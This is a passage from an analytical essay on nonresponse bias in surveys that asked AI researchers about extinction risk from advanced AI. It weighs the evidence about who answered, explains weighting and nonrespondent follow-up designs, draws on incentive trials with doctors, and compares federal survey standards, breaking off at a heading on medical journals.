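Few respondents reported a deep interest in the subject, which suggests that campaigners did not answer the survey in large numbers. Asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3 percent chose "a great deal", which the survey explained as a particular interest. For the question of when such machines might arrive, 7.6 percent chose it, compared with 8 percent in 2016, so the publicity after ChatGPT evidently did not raise the share of enthusiasts among respondents.

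Grace uses the 10.3 percent as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community. She thinks this community probably does respond more often. Its members tend to know about the survey, and a few have written to check that colleagues who care about safety received an invitation. But even if all of the 10.3 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, removing them would lower the share of respondents this worried from 38 percent to 31, which is still a large minority.

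This rules out the possibility that committed campaigners dominated the sample, but it is weaker evidence on whether people with a milder interest were more likely to respond. About 40 percent of respondents had thought about the subject either "a lot", meaning enough to have their own views, or "a great deal". It is impossible to tell whether that is high or low for the field, because nobody has asked the nonrespondents.

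Grace's best argument concerns respondents who had thought about these impacts only "a little" or "very little". They had at most discussed them a few times, so they are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn others about AI. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for respondents as a whole. If people who wanted to give such a warning had raised the overall median, this group's median should have been lower.

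The argument has gaps. People can have a gut feeling about AI without having thought about it much, and that feeling might affect whether they click on the survey link. Researchers who once considered the risk carefully, dismissed it and now ignore anything connected with it would be missing from every group. Also, so many people answer exactly 5 percent that the median can stay there even if the mix of respondents changes a good deal.

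A comparison quoted earlier seems to contradict Grace's argument, but it can't be right. In a table by Grace and colleagues, 71 percent of the respondents who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, against 34 percent of those who had thought little. With a gap that large, even a modest excess of interested people would inflate the results badly. But if 71 percent of a group answer above 10 percent, the group's median must also be above 10 percent, and another table in the same paper gives a median of 5 percent for those who had thought a lot.

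The totals are also implausible. If the table were right, the two groups would contain about 1,000 people who gave more than 10 percent, which is nearly everyone in the survey who gave 10 percent or more. Fewer than 3 percent of the respondents with a moderate interest could then have given more than 10 percent. The table's figures for extremely good outcomes are also inconsistent with the published medians, so somebody probably mixed up the numbers. The evidence that specialists are more worried than their colleagues is therefore much weaker than the table suggests, and the gap between medians of 9 and 5 percent is a better guide.

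### Comparing the people who answered with those who didn't

A team knows some things about the people who ignored it, because researchers have web pages and citation records. AI Impacts first used these for the 2016 survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not responded. (They don't explain why they have details of 406 respondents when they count only 352 responses.)

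| 2016 survey | Respondents | Nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Average number of citations | 2,740 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |

The paper calls the differences small. That is fair for the regions, where chance could easily explain them, but it understates the differences in the other three rows, which are all statistically significant. Women were about half as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and respondents had on average two and a half fewer years of experience.

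Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work at universities and had a lower h-index, which measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. Men made up 91 percent of respondents and 89 percent of nonrespondents. They found no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias".

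The 2022 survey has no comparison of respondents with nonrespondents. In the comments on *2022 ai expert survey results*, one person wrote that there was no data on selection bias and no obvious way to measure it, and someone advised comparing demographics. AI Impacts did this for the next survey, using public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents.

| Group, 2023 survey | How common among respondents, relative to nonrespondents or to the whole list | What respondents in the group thought |
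|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | Same 5% median for extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
| Asia | 84% | 10% median for extinction, against 5% for Europe and North America |

The middle column mixes two measures. In the published paper, the figures for industry and women compare respondents with nonrespondents, while the other two compare a group's response rate with the average for the list. An earlier version by Grace and colleagues describes all four in the second way. The difference is small, because at a response rate of 15 percent, 61 percent on the first measure is about 65 percent on the second. The Asian figure is also ambiguous. It refers to people in Asia in the paper, but to people with first degrees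 from Asia in AI Impacts' later account. The opinions in the last column are from people with first degrees from Asia.

#### Do these gaps change the results?

Busy, senior and well-paid people answer less often, as one would expect of a survey that offers $50. How much each gap changes the result depends on how far the group's opinions differ from everyone else's. Women are only about a tenth of the field, so even if the share of women who are worried differed from the share of men by 20 percentage points, correcting for women's underrepresentation would change the result by less than a point. Industry staff are a larger group and the most underrepresented, but those who answered had the same median response as academics.

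People with Asian first degrees gave higher chances of extinction, so the shortage of Asian respondents made the field look less worried, not more worried as critics suspect. Grace points this out herself, and she is right about the direction, though the effect is probably small.

Differences in response by seniority may bias the results the other way. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect on opinions. That is true when it is measured by citations, but respondents with more experience were less worried. Among those with at least 5 years in their current field, 54 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 51 percent of those with at least 10 years and 48 percent of those with at least 20. If long-serving researchers were less likely to answer in 2023, as they were in 2016, the results slightly overstate researchers' worry. The gap between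 newer and longer-serving researchers is under 10 points, so the error is likely to be a point or two at most.

### The same demographics with different opinions

These comparisons can reveal bias only if it shows up in something the team measured. Suppose a team invites 4,000 academic researchers and 1,000 who work in companies, and 40 percent of each group are worried. A quarter of the worried researchers answer, and an eighth of the others do.

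| | Invited | Worried respondents | Other respondents | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 4,000 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| Company staff | 1,000 | 100 | 75 | 175 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **500** | **375** | **875** |

Academics make up 80 percent of both the list and the respondents, so the check shows a perfect match. Yet 57 percent of respondents are worried, compared with 40 percent of those invited. If the team added gender, citations and country to the check, and none of them was related to worry, every row would match and the error would still be 17 points.

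AI Impacts found that most demographic characteristics had no statistically significant association with opinions about how advanced AI would turn out. Grace and colleagues treat this as good news, and it is partly reassuring, since having too few industry staff does little harm if they think like everyone else. But it also means that comparing respondents and nonrespondents by gender or citation count can reveal little about whether their opinions differ. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2017, writing that they could rule out large bias from the variables they had measured, but not bias from others.

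Besides surveying a new sample in 2019, the team wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 of them replied. The organisers already had the 2016 opinions of the whole group, including the 268 who did not reply, which gave them a rare chance to check whether people who had been worried in 2016 were more likely to respond again. The comparison that Zhang and colleagues describe covers only demographics. It found that 14 percent of those who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29 percent of those who did not. Comparing opinions would address the question of whether worried researchers answer more often, but would not settle it, because everyone in the group had agreed to take the first survey.

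In the 2019 survey, the median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys of authors at the same conferences. A different mix of respondents might explain the gap, but so might a difference in the questions. The 2019 question was about machines that could do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker, a lower bar than AI Impacts' machines that beat humans at everything. We can't separate these two explanations with the published data.

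### Refusing on principle

There is a little direct evidence that some researchers decline surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts sent tens of thousands of researchers a link where those who didn't want to take the survey could quickly say why, and 12 used it. Two of the 12 said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down, or long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems".

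Grace thinks such refusals could conceivably account for about 10 percent of nonrespondents, though she considers that unlikely, and she says the effect would be small even then, which the arithmetic supports. If 10 percent of the nonrespondents in 2023 were unworried people who refused on principle, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share of researchers giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance would fall from 38 percent to 35 percent, and the median estimate would stay at 5 percent.

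But two out of 12 is 17 percent, and at that rate the median would fall just below 5. A sample of 12 is too small to distinguish between these cases. People who explain a refusal are hardly a random selection of nonrespondents, and even if they were, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 48 percent. Grace also notes that "don't have time" is ambiguous, because someone more concerned about AI might have found the time.

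#### The critics in *Scientific American*

The best-known criticism of the 2023 round is Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Three of the researchers it quotes were invited to take the survey, and each illustrates a different way that opinion can relate to whether someone responds.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His refusal, which leverage-saliency theory predicts once the topic becomes visible, removed a sceptical answer from the data. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam also disliked the questions about extinction, calling them "baseless speculation", but he took part and regretted it only later. His answers are in the results, so the survey did reach some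 of its critics.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. Her reason had nothing to do with extinction. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". AI Impacts' own figures support her suspicion about junior people, since highly cited authors responded less often, but they don't show that this distorted the results much. Her suspicion about people keen to be heard remains untested.

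The article shows that some researchers refuse to answer on principle, but its three cases don't show how common this is, because a journalist looking for critics will find some. The cases therefore don't fully support the headline. To show that the survey exaggerates the risk, the critics would need reason to think that people like Dietterich greatly outnumber worried researchers who also didn't answer.

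The article also raises AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put much effort into warning about AI. Grace told the magazine that criticism of this funding was "probably hard to head off", and said that she had written about the arguments against expecting extinction and that her colleagues' views varied. In AI Impacts' later account, she adds that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then create some to please funders. This is a good answer to the charge that the team rigged the survey, but researchers who distrust the movement may still have deleted the email when they saw who was asking.

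#### An argument on a forum

A more careful exchange followed in January 2024, when Grace posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter called lilly praised the work but doubted surveys with low response rates. The commenter wrote that many AI researchers did not seem very concerned about risk, so they might not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently if they had. Grace replied that the invitation had not been that specific about the topic. She also asked where the impression of an unconcerned field came from, and why it was less biased than the survey.

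Grace's question is fair, because an impression formed in conversation with colleagues is itself a small survey, with no sampling list and no record of who was left out. But lilly's argument doesn't require most of the field to be unconcerned. In the survey, 42 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, so there are many unconcerned researchers, and they could have been more reluctant to answer. The vague invitation makes strong reluctance less likely but doesn't rule it out.

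The commenter also suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each. Grace said she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. That would be surprising if it held up in a proper trial. AI Impacts now lists paying some respondents much more than $50, and measuring the effect, as something it could still do.

### How strong would the tilt have to be?

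Grace argues that only massive bias could have produced the headline result, a median of 5 percent. We can calculate how much bias it would take for the question about extremely bad outcomes, where 58 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 5 percent and 42 percent gave less. The true median would fall below 5 percent if people in the higher group were more than 1.37 times as likely to answer as people in the lower one. It would rise to 10 percent if people who put the chance at 10 percent or more were about 0.6 times as likely to answer as the rest.

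A ratio of 1.37 isn't very large. It is close to the effect of interest in a topic that Groves, Presser and Dipko found, and smaller than the gap between academics and industry staff in AI Impacts' own data. Opinions about extinction probably have a weaker effect, because they can affect the decision to respond only if the recipient guesses what the survey contains, whereas a job in industry directly affects how much spare time a researcher has and how attractive $50 looks. Still, none of the checks could have detected a ratio of 1.37. The median is therefore less certain than Grace suggests, although a true median of 3 or 4 percent would not be reassuring either.

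The finding that many researchers are worried is more robust. If worried people were one and a half times as likely to answer, the 38 percent would correspond to 29 percent of everyone invited. If they were two thirds as likely, it would be 48 percent. For the figure to fall to 10 percent, worried people would have to be more than five times as likely to answer. That is very hard to reconcile with the vague invitation and with the fact that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

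Most of the evidence modestly suggests that worried researchers are overrepresented. Safety researchers are keen to take part, the only recorded refusals on principle came from people who disliked the survey's emphasis, and respondents seem to be less experienced than the field. The shortage of Asian respondents suggests the opposite bias. The true share seems more likely to be somewhat below 38 percent than above it, but the evidence isn't good enough to correct the figure.

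The same tilt in a certifying survey would make its result more cautious. If people with doubts about safety were one and a half times as likely to answer as their colleagues, a result of 90 percent agreement would mean that about 93 percent of the people invited agreed. But a government could not count on this tilt, because nobody could play down the survey's topic, and the people with the strongest reason to answer might be those whose employers were waiting for permission to build.

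## Can follow-up or weighting repair the gap?

When respondents may differ from nonrespondents, a survey team can adjust the answers it has or follow up with the people who did not respond. Many teams do neither. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the survey-based articles that five leading economics journals published between 2015 and mid-2020. Nearly half of the articles did not discuss nonresponse bias, and only 16 percent of those that had collected their own data weighted it.

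### Weighting the answers

Weighting gives more influence to answers from groups that responded at lower rates. For example, if a team invites 10,000 researchers and university staff answer more readily than company staff, weighting would make each company answer count for more.

| | Invited | Answered | Agree that development will be safe | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University staff | 7,000 | 1,260 | 70% | 5.6 |
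| Company staff | 3,000 | 240 | 90% | 12.5 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,500** | **73%** | |

Company staff make up 30 percent of the list but only 16 percent of the answers. To correct for this, the team counts each university answer as 7,000/1,260, or about 5.6 people, and each company answer as 3,000/240, or 12.5. This raises the result from 73 percent to 76 percent (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 90).

This simple version is *post-stratification*. It becomes awkward with several characteristics at once, because two types of employer, ten countries and five bands of citations make 100 groups, and some will have no respondents. *Raking* avoids this problem by matching the totals for each characteristic separately. The team adjusts the weights until the employer totals match the list, then does the same for countries, which slightly changes the employer totals, and repeats these adjustments until all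 the totals match. In *inverse propensity weighting*, the team uses a statistical model to estimate each person's response propensity from their characteristics, and each respondent's weight is 1 divided by that propensity. For the table above, this gives the same weights as before, since 1/0.18 is 5.6 and 1/0.08 is 12.5.

All these methods assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone answers is unrelated to their opinion. Statisticians call this assumption *missing at random*. Under this assumption, the 240 company staff who answered have to be representative of the 2,760 who did not.

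If the assumption fails, weighting can make a result worse. Suppose that in both groups, people who agree were one and a half times as likely to answer as people who don't. The true shares would then be 61 percent in universities and 86 percent in companies, or 68 percent overall. The unweighted 73 percent would be 5 points too high, and the weighted 76 percent would be 8 points too high. The error grows because the shortage of company staff had been offsetting part of it, and weighting corrects that shortage.

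### What the public record leaves out

A team can look up the citations, country, employer and publications of authors on a conference list. AI Impacts found that these characteristics mostly have little to do with opinions about AI, so weighting by them would barely change a result, however biased it was. In the earlier example where the demographics matched perfectly, every weight would be equal and the 17-point error would remain.

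A survey team would most like to know how much the researchers who don't reply care about the subject, which can matter a great deal. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* went to two groups of scientists, those who had published a study's plan before collecting the data and those who had published only studies without such a plan. About 65 percent of the first group gave usable answers, compared with 3 percent of the second. The comparison isn't clean, because the experienced scientists came from the team's own contact database. Still, if the team had pooled the two groups, 84 percent of its answers would have come from a fifth of the people it reached, and weighting by country or seniority would probably have done little to correct the imbalance.

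A researcher's field is at best a rough guide to their interest in a survey's topic. *Invitation appeals and STEM academic scientists research participation* reports six experiments on the wording of survey invitations. Public health academics seemed about 15 percentage points more likely to answer health surveys when the invitation contained more information, but the effect was only weakly significant and did not appear in other subgroups. The paper concludes that field may capture interest only partially. An AI team could similarly give extra weight to people who have never written about safety, but that group includes some who worry about it privately and others who think it is nonsense.

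Opinion can also affect who answers in expensive surveys with much higher response rates. A 2026 analysis by Tyler and colleagues found that Trump supporters were less likely to take part in the 2020 American National Election Study, which had a response rate of 37 percent, and less likely to finish if they did. Verasight, a polling company with a commercial interest in the shortcomings of such surveys, quotes the analysis but did not conduct it.

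#### A test against Norwegian records

Researchers can rarely check whether weighting has worked, because they don't know what the nonrespondents would have said. One exception is a survey that Dutz and colleagues ran with Norway's statistical agency in April 2020, which asked a random sample of adults how the first COVID-19 lockdown had affected their work. About 47 percent of those invited online completed the survey. Government records contained the earnings and employment of everyone invited, including those who never replied.

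The participants were better off than the population. In the group offered the largest incentive, 58 percent had a job after the lockdown, 8 points above the true rate. Anyone comparing that figure with the true rate before the lockdown, 57 percent, would have concluded that employment had hardly changed, when it had fallen by 7 points.

Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling left substantial errors. In the same group, the survey overstated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 points before weighting and by 4.6 points afterwards. Dutz and colleagues tried several other adjustments, including machine learning, and got similar results.

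The Norwegian data concern employment rather than opinions, so we can infer little about AI researchers from the size of these errors. But weighting had a better chance of working in Norway than it would with a conference list, because the Norwegian characteristics strongly predicted both employment and participation, whereas the public facts about AI authors hardly predict their opinions.

### Pursuing a random few

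In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to learn about nonrespondents without assuming that they resemble anyone else. As Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018) explain in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, the team first mails everyone a cheap questionnaire, then sends interviewers, who are expensive, to a random sample of the people who didn't reply. This is the original form of nonresponse follow-up, also known as a two-phase design.

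A random sample of nonrespondents represents all nonrespondents, provided that the people sampled answer. Following up with only a sample lets staff try much harder with each person. It also removes the temptation to go for "quick wins", meaning people much like those who have already answered. Thompson and colleagues note that staff may do this when they have to raise the response rate among all nonrespondents.

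Suppose a team surveys 1,500 randomly chosen researchers and 300 answer. Of those 300, 95 percent agree that superintelligence will be developed safely. The team then randomly picks 300 of the 1,200 nonrespondents and persuades 240 of them to answer. Of those 240, 85 percent agree.

| | Researchers | Share of the sample | Answers | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first invitation | 300 | 20% | 300 | 95% |
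| Did not answer it | 1,200 | 80% | 240, from 300 pursued | 85% |

The estimate for the whole sample is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 85, or 87 percent. The first 300 answers alone would have given 95 percent, so the survey would have missed more than half of the dissent.

The response rate also needs weighting, because each pursued researcher stands for four silent ones. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, gives the formula

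response rate = (*c*₁ + *kc*₂) / *e*,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the answers from the two phases, *k* is the number of silent people whom each pursued person stands for, and *e* is the number of eligible people in the original sample. Here it is (300 + 4 × 240)/1,500, or 84 percent.

The follow-up greatly narrows the worst-case bounds, which run from 19 to 99 percent after the first phase. After the second, the only unknown opinions are those of the 60 pursued researchers who never answered. They represent 240 people, or 16 percent of the sample. If none of those 240 agree, the true share is about 73 percent, and if they all do, it is about 89 percent. Sampling error adds another 3 or 4 points at each end.

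Thompson and colleagues warn that the extra sampling error can cancel out the whole reduction in bias, although in this example an 8-point correction is well worth it. People outside the follow-up sample may also answer late. Strictly, the team should discard their answers, because those in the follow-up sample already represent them, but it would have trouble explaining why it discarded a late answer from a prominent critic of AI safety. Survey managers find discarding late answers "extremely distasteful", according to Thompson and colleagues, who keep them, accept a little bias, and start the follow-up late so that there are few of them.

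### Three replies from 28 researchers

At least one survey of AI experts has tried this. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about 550 people when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and whether the result would be good or bad (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They invited participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. If people are counted once for each group they belonged to, 31 percent answered.

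Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought such machines were unlikely, or that the whole idea was confused, would not reply. Their letter asked recipients to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". This did not persuade Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and had given a keynote speech at one of the conferences. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that even drawing it up was a waste of time.

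Müller and Bostrom picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from the conference where Dreyfus had spoken and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged each by personal email to respond, explaining that an answer would help measure bias. Three replied. The two highly cited authors expected the machines sooner than their group's average and median. The conference participant's date for a 50 percent chance was nine years earlier than the group's average but 55 years later than its median. Müller and Bostrom reported no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected a later arrival, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence.

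Müller and Bostrom's follow-up was too small to support any conclusion. Even if three randomly chosen people all hold the same view, the share of their group who hold it could be as low as 29 percent. And the three who replied weren't a random sample of nonrespondents, since 25 of the 28 people approached didn't reply the second time either. Anyone who shared Dreyfus's reasons for refusing would most likely be among the 25. The follow-up raised the weighted response rate for the most cited authors from 29 percent to about 37 percent at most. Müller and Bostrom had the right design and were unusual in trying it, but one more email was too weak a second phase.

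### Comparing early and late answers

An easier check is to compare people who answered at once with those who needed reminders. Late respondents serve as a stand-in for nonrespondents, because they would have been nonrespondents if the team had stopped sooner. Survey software records when each answer arrives, so the comparison takes little extra work.

Using the comparison to correct the estimate is harder. Suppose 8 percent of a list answer the first email and 92 percent of them agree, and another 7 percent answer after reminders and 88 percent of them agree. If the remaining 85 percent of the list agree at the same rate as the late respondents, the true share is about 88 percent. If agreement instead keeps falling through the rest of the list at the rate it fell between the two groups, the true share is about 67 percent. The data fit both possibilities equally well. *A Nonresponse Bias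 Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) presents a formal version of this correction that needs less data than comparable methods. But any such method has to assume something about the people who never answer, and when they are 85 percent of the list, the result depends almost entirely on that assumption.

In a survey of opinions, people's answers can also change during follow-up. Someone's salary in March is the same whether they report it in April or May, but a researcher's view of AI safety might change if a laboratory has an accident between the first email and the last reminder. Late answers would then differ from early ones even if the same kind of people gave them.

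### Paying some people more

Randomised payments provide a stronger test. The survey team offers different amounts to randomly chosen groups, so the groups should hold the same opinions on average. If more people answer in the better-paid group and the results differ, whether people answer must be related to their opinions, as long as the money doesn't change what they say.

The team can also work out what the extra respondents think. Let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the response rates in the low-paid and high-paid groups, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ the shares who agree. If nobody is put off by a larger payment, the share who agree among the people whom the extra money brought in is

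(*r*₁*p*₁ − *r*₀*p*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀).

For example, suppose 15 percent of researchers would answer for $50, and 90 percent of them would agree. If the payment were $500, 30 percent would answer, and 84 percent of them would agree. Among those who answered only for the larger payment, the agreement rate would be (0.252 − 0.135)/0.15, or 78 percent. Overall agreement would fall by only 6 percentage points, but the added group's rate of dissent would be 22 percent, more than twice the 10 percent among those who would answer for $50.

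The Norwegian survey included such an experiment. Dutz and colleagues offered people either nothing or a 1 to 10 percent chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 46 percent with no incentive and 52 percent with the highest ones. Among people who would take part for nothing, 3 percent had lost their jobs or been sent home without work after the lockdown, compared with 32 percent of those who took part only because of the higher incentives. The survey answers were enough to show nonresponse bias without any government records.

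But the extra participants did not make the survey more accurate. Before the lockdown, participants offered no incentive had earned on average 18 percent more than the population, and those offered the highest incentives had earned 30 percent more. The incentives had attracted people even less like the remaining nonparticipants.

Dutz and colleagues then tried to use the experiment to correct the results with standard methods. About 65 percent of participants had a job before the lockdown, compared with a true figure of 57 percent. Two common ways of extending the pattern to nonparticipants gave estimates of 77 and 83 percent, both less accurate than the uncorrected figure.

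Dutz and colleagues suggest that there were two kinds of nonparticipant. Some had seen the invitation and decided that it wasn't worth their time, and these tended to have good jobs. Others had never noticed it, and these were less likely to be working. Payments brought in more of the first group, while reminders reached people who had missed the earlier messages. Those who answered after a late reminder did have lower earnings and employment. In this case, comparing early and late answers would have correctly shown the direction of the nonresponse bias, while relying on the payments would have suggested the opposite direction. A model that used both reminders and payments gave estimates closer to the truth than the other methods did.

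The same split probably exists among AI researchers. An engineer at a leading company may decide that $50 isn't worth 16 minutes, while a student who has changed universities never sees the email. Their opinions could differ from respondents' opinions in opposite directions. The model of Dutz and colleagues might help, but it assumes that answers do not depend on when people give them. Dutz and colleagues say this assumption is less attractive for attitudes and beliefs about the future.

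The much larger payments that AI Impacts lists as a possible improvement could serve as such a test, but only with large groups. If the team used groups of about 1,000, as in its 2023 pilot, and got 150 answers from one group and 100 from the other, the share holding a given view would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before the team could rule out chance.

### Getting busy professionals to answer

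A two-phase survey depends on persuading most of the people it pursues, so it matters how much extra effort can raise the response rate. Many of the relevant trials involve doctors, who, like AI researchers, are busy and well paid. Wilson, Petticrew and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of a Financial Incentive on Health Researchers’ Response*, tested a promised gift voucher on scientists who led publicly funded health research in Britain. Hawa, Bane and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Incentives on Physician Participation in Research Surveys*, emailed about 20,800 American neurologists and related specialists, promising up to $75, and they also cite two earlier trials of cheques and cash. *Comparison of up-front cash cards and checks as incentives for participation* covers primary care clinicians. *A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation*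 most resembles a second phase, because all 200 doctors in it had already ignored a series of emails.

| People invited | Weaker offer | Response | Stronger offer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK health researchers | No mention of payment | 20% | £10 voucher promised | 27% |
| US neurologists | Nothing | 1.1% | $75 promised | 2.9% |
| Doctors, earlier trial | Cheque promised | 10% | Cash enclosed | 34% |
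| Doctors, earlier trial | $20 cheque | 52% | $50 cheque | 68% |
| Primary care clinicians | Cash card up front | 42% | Cheque up front | 54% |
| Emergency doctors silent to email | Posted letter | 9% | Letter with a $2 bill | 36% |

Promises of money by email did little. The difference among the health researchers could have been chance, and an offer of $75 persuaded fewer than 3 percent of the neurologists. Money that arrives with the request works much better, even in tiny amounts. The emergency doctors could earn $200 by completing the survey. Of those sent an unloaded debit card to make that promise more vivid, 23 percent responded, compared with 36 percent of those sent a $2 bill. With only about 50 doctors in each group, that gap could be chance, but the advantage of either over a plain letter probably isn't.

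Hawa and colleagues say that paying in advance would be too expensive for a list as long as theirs. Paying 300 researchers in a follow-up sample in advance would be cheap, although posting banknotes to dozens of countries would be inconvenient.

Changing the means of contact also helps. After four emailed reminders, 35 percent of the health researchers surveyed by Wilson and colleagues had either completed the questionnaire or refused. The team then posted a paper copy to the rest, and 48 percent eventually completed the survey, about a fifth of them on paper. Two respondents said they were often away from their desks and found paper easier. *Increasing response rates from physicians in oncology research*, a review of earlier trials, found that paper did better than email and other formats in seven of eight studies. *A method for achieving high response rates in national surveys* found that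 American primary care doctors responded best to nine emails followed by up to three posted requests, the last with features such as a handwritten address.

AI surveys have less to gain from the methods they already use. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a review that pools many trials, finds that advance notice of a postal survey raises the odds of a response by 36 percent and that follow-up contact raises them by 33 percent. Either would raise a 15 percent response rate to about 19 percent. AI Impacts used both in 2023, so its 15 percent response rate already includes any gain from them.

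None of these trials came near the 80 percent response rate in the worked example. The best result with people who had already ignored a survey was 36 percent, using the $2 bill, and interviewers in two American household surveys that Smith describes got about 40 percent. If only 36 percent of the 300 pursued researchers answered, and 85 percent of those agreed, the estimate would still be 87 percent. But the weighted response rate would drop to 49 percent and the worst-case bounds would widen to between 43 and 95 percent, so they would no longer guarantee that a majority agreed.

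A government could try harder to get responses than any of these teams did. Paying $500 to each of 240 researchers would cost $120,000, not much more than AI Impacts paid respondents in 2023, and a respected colleague could phone or visit each of them. Nobody has tested whether this would persuade enough AI researchers, some of whom earn so much that $500 is trivial. It would certainly not have persuaded Dreyfus, who refused on principle. If a fifth of the silent researchers would do the same, no payment could raise the response rate among them above 80 percent.

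## What do other fields require when answers are missing?

Some researchers would not respond even to an expensive follow-up, so a government would have to decide how much nonresponse it could accept. Statistical agencies, medical journals and drug regulators regularly make similar decisions. Climate scientists have even measured a scientific consensus with surveys that most invitees did not answer.

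### Official statistics

The Office of Management and Budget's *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006) sets 20 standards for surveys by US federal agencies. Agencies must follow the standards, and each comes with guidelines that describe best practice. The guidelines include figures for three kinds of missing data:

| Share | Figure | What the agency should do below it |
|---|---|---|
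| Eligible people invited who respond | 80% | Analyse nonresponse bias |
| Respondents who answer a given question | 70% | Analyse the bias for that question |
| Target population on the sampling frame | 85% (above 95% is desirable) | Evaluate the possible bias |

The 2023 round of ESPAI would need the first analysis, since only 15 percent responded. It would not need the second, because at least 90 percent of the people who saw each question answered it. It may need the third, depending on the target population. AI Impacts found email addresses for 92 percent of the authors at its six venues, but nobody knows what share of all AI researchers those authors make up.

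An agency with a response rate of 40 percent can still publish its results if it examines the bias and reports what it finds, so none of these figures is a pass mark. The binding standard contains no percentage. It tells agencies to aim for the highest practical response rate, "commensurate with the importance of survey uses", and to analyse bias whenever response rates or anything else suggest a problem. In practice, however, the 80 percent figure is treated as a rule. The FCSM's *Nonresponse Bias Subcommittee*, part of a federal committee on survey methods, describes it as a requirement for all federal surveys. The Office's 2016 addendum dealt with testing questions in interviews and did not change the figure.

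The Office of Management and Budget suggests several ways to analyze nonresponse. An agency can compare respondents with nonrespondents using facts from the sampling frame, as AI Impacts did. It can also compare its results with an outside record, but none exists for AI researchers' opinions. Or it can draw a random subsample of nonrespondents and pursue them more intensively, which the Office recommends when response is low and the agency can't afford to pursue everyone.

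The US agency for education statistics, NCES, is stricter. Its *Statistical Standards* require it to evaluate nonresponse bias before releasing any data if the response rate is below 85 percent. They also warn that following up nonrespondents may be less useful if fewer than 70 percent of them answer. None of the attempts described earlier to get answers from doctors who hadn't responded would have met that threshold. NCES also suggests reporting the bias as a multiple of the standard error, which would show readers when a margin of error is too small to cover the likely error.

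#### A survey that samples its nonrespondents

The General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, has routinely used a subsample since 2004, according to *An Examination of Demographic and Substantive Differences between Early and Late Respondests* (Wells, 2024). Before 2020, its organisers picked half of the remaining cases at random about halfway through the fieldwork, concentrated on those and dropped the rest.

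The survey has since moved partly online. In 2022 NORC, the research organisation that runs it, randomly assigned people to one of two sequences. In the first, interviewers visited people and NORC then invited nonrespondents to answer online. In the second, NORC invited people to answer online and then sent interviewers to a subsample of those who had not replied. The two sequences had similar response rates and gave comparable results, but starting online cost less per completed interview. AI researchers already get their survey invitations by email, so the second sequence would be the natural one to copy for them.

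NORC says its 2024 materials included reminders by FedEx, a postcard offering an in-person interview, and a "last chance" package. Even so, its survey, one of the best-run social surveys in the United States, had a weighted response rate of 44.6 percent that year by NORC's own figures, compared with about 70 percent in 2004.

### Medical journals

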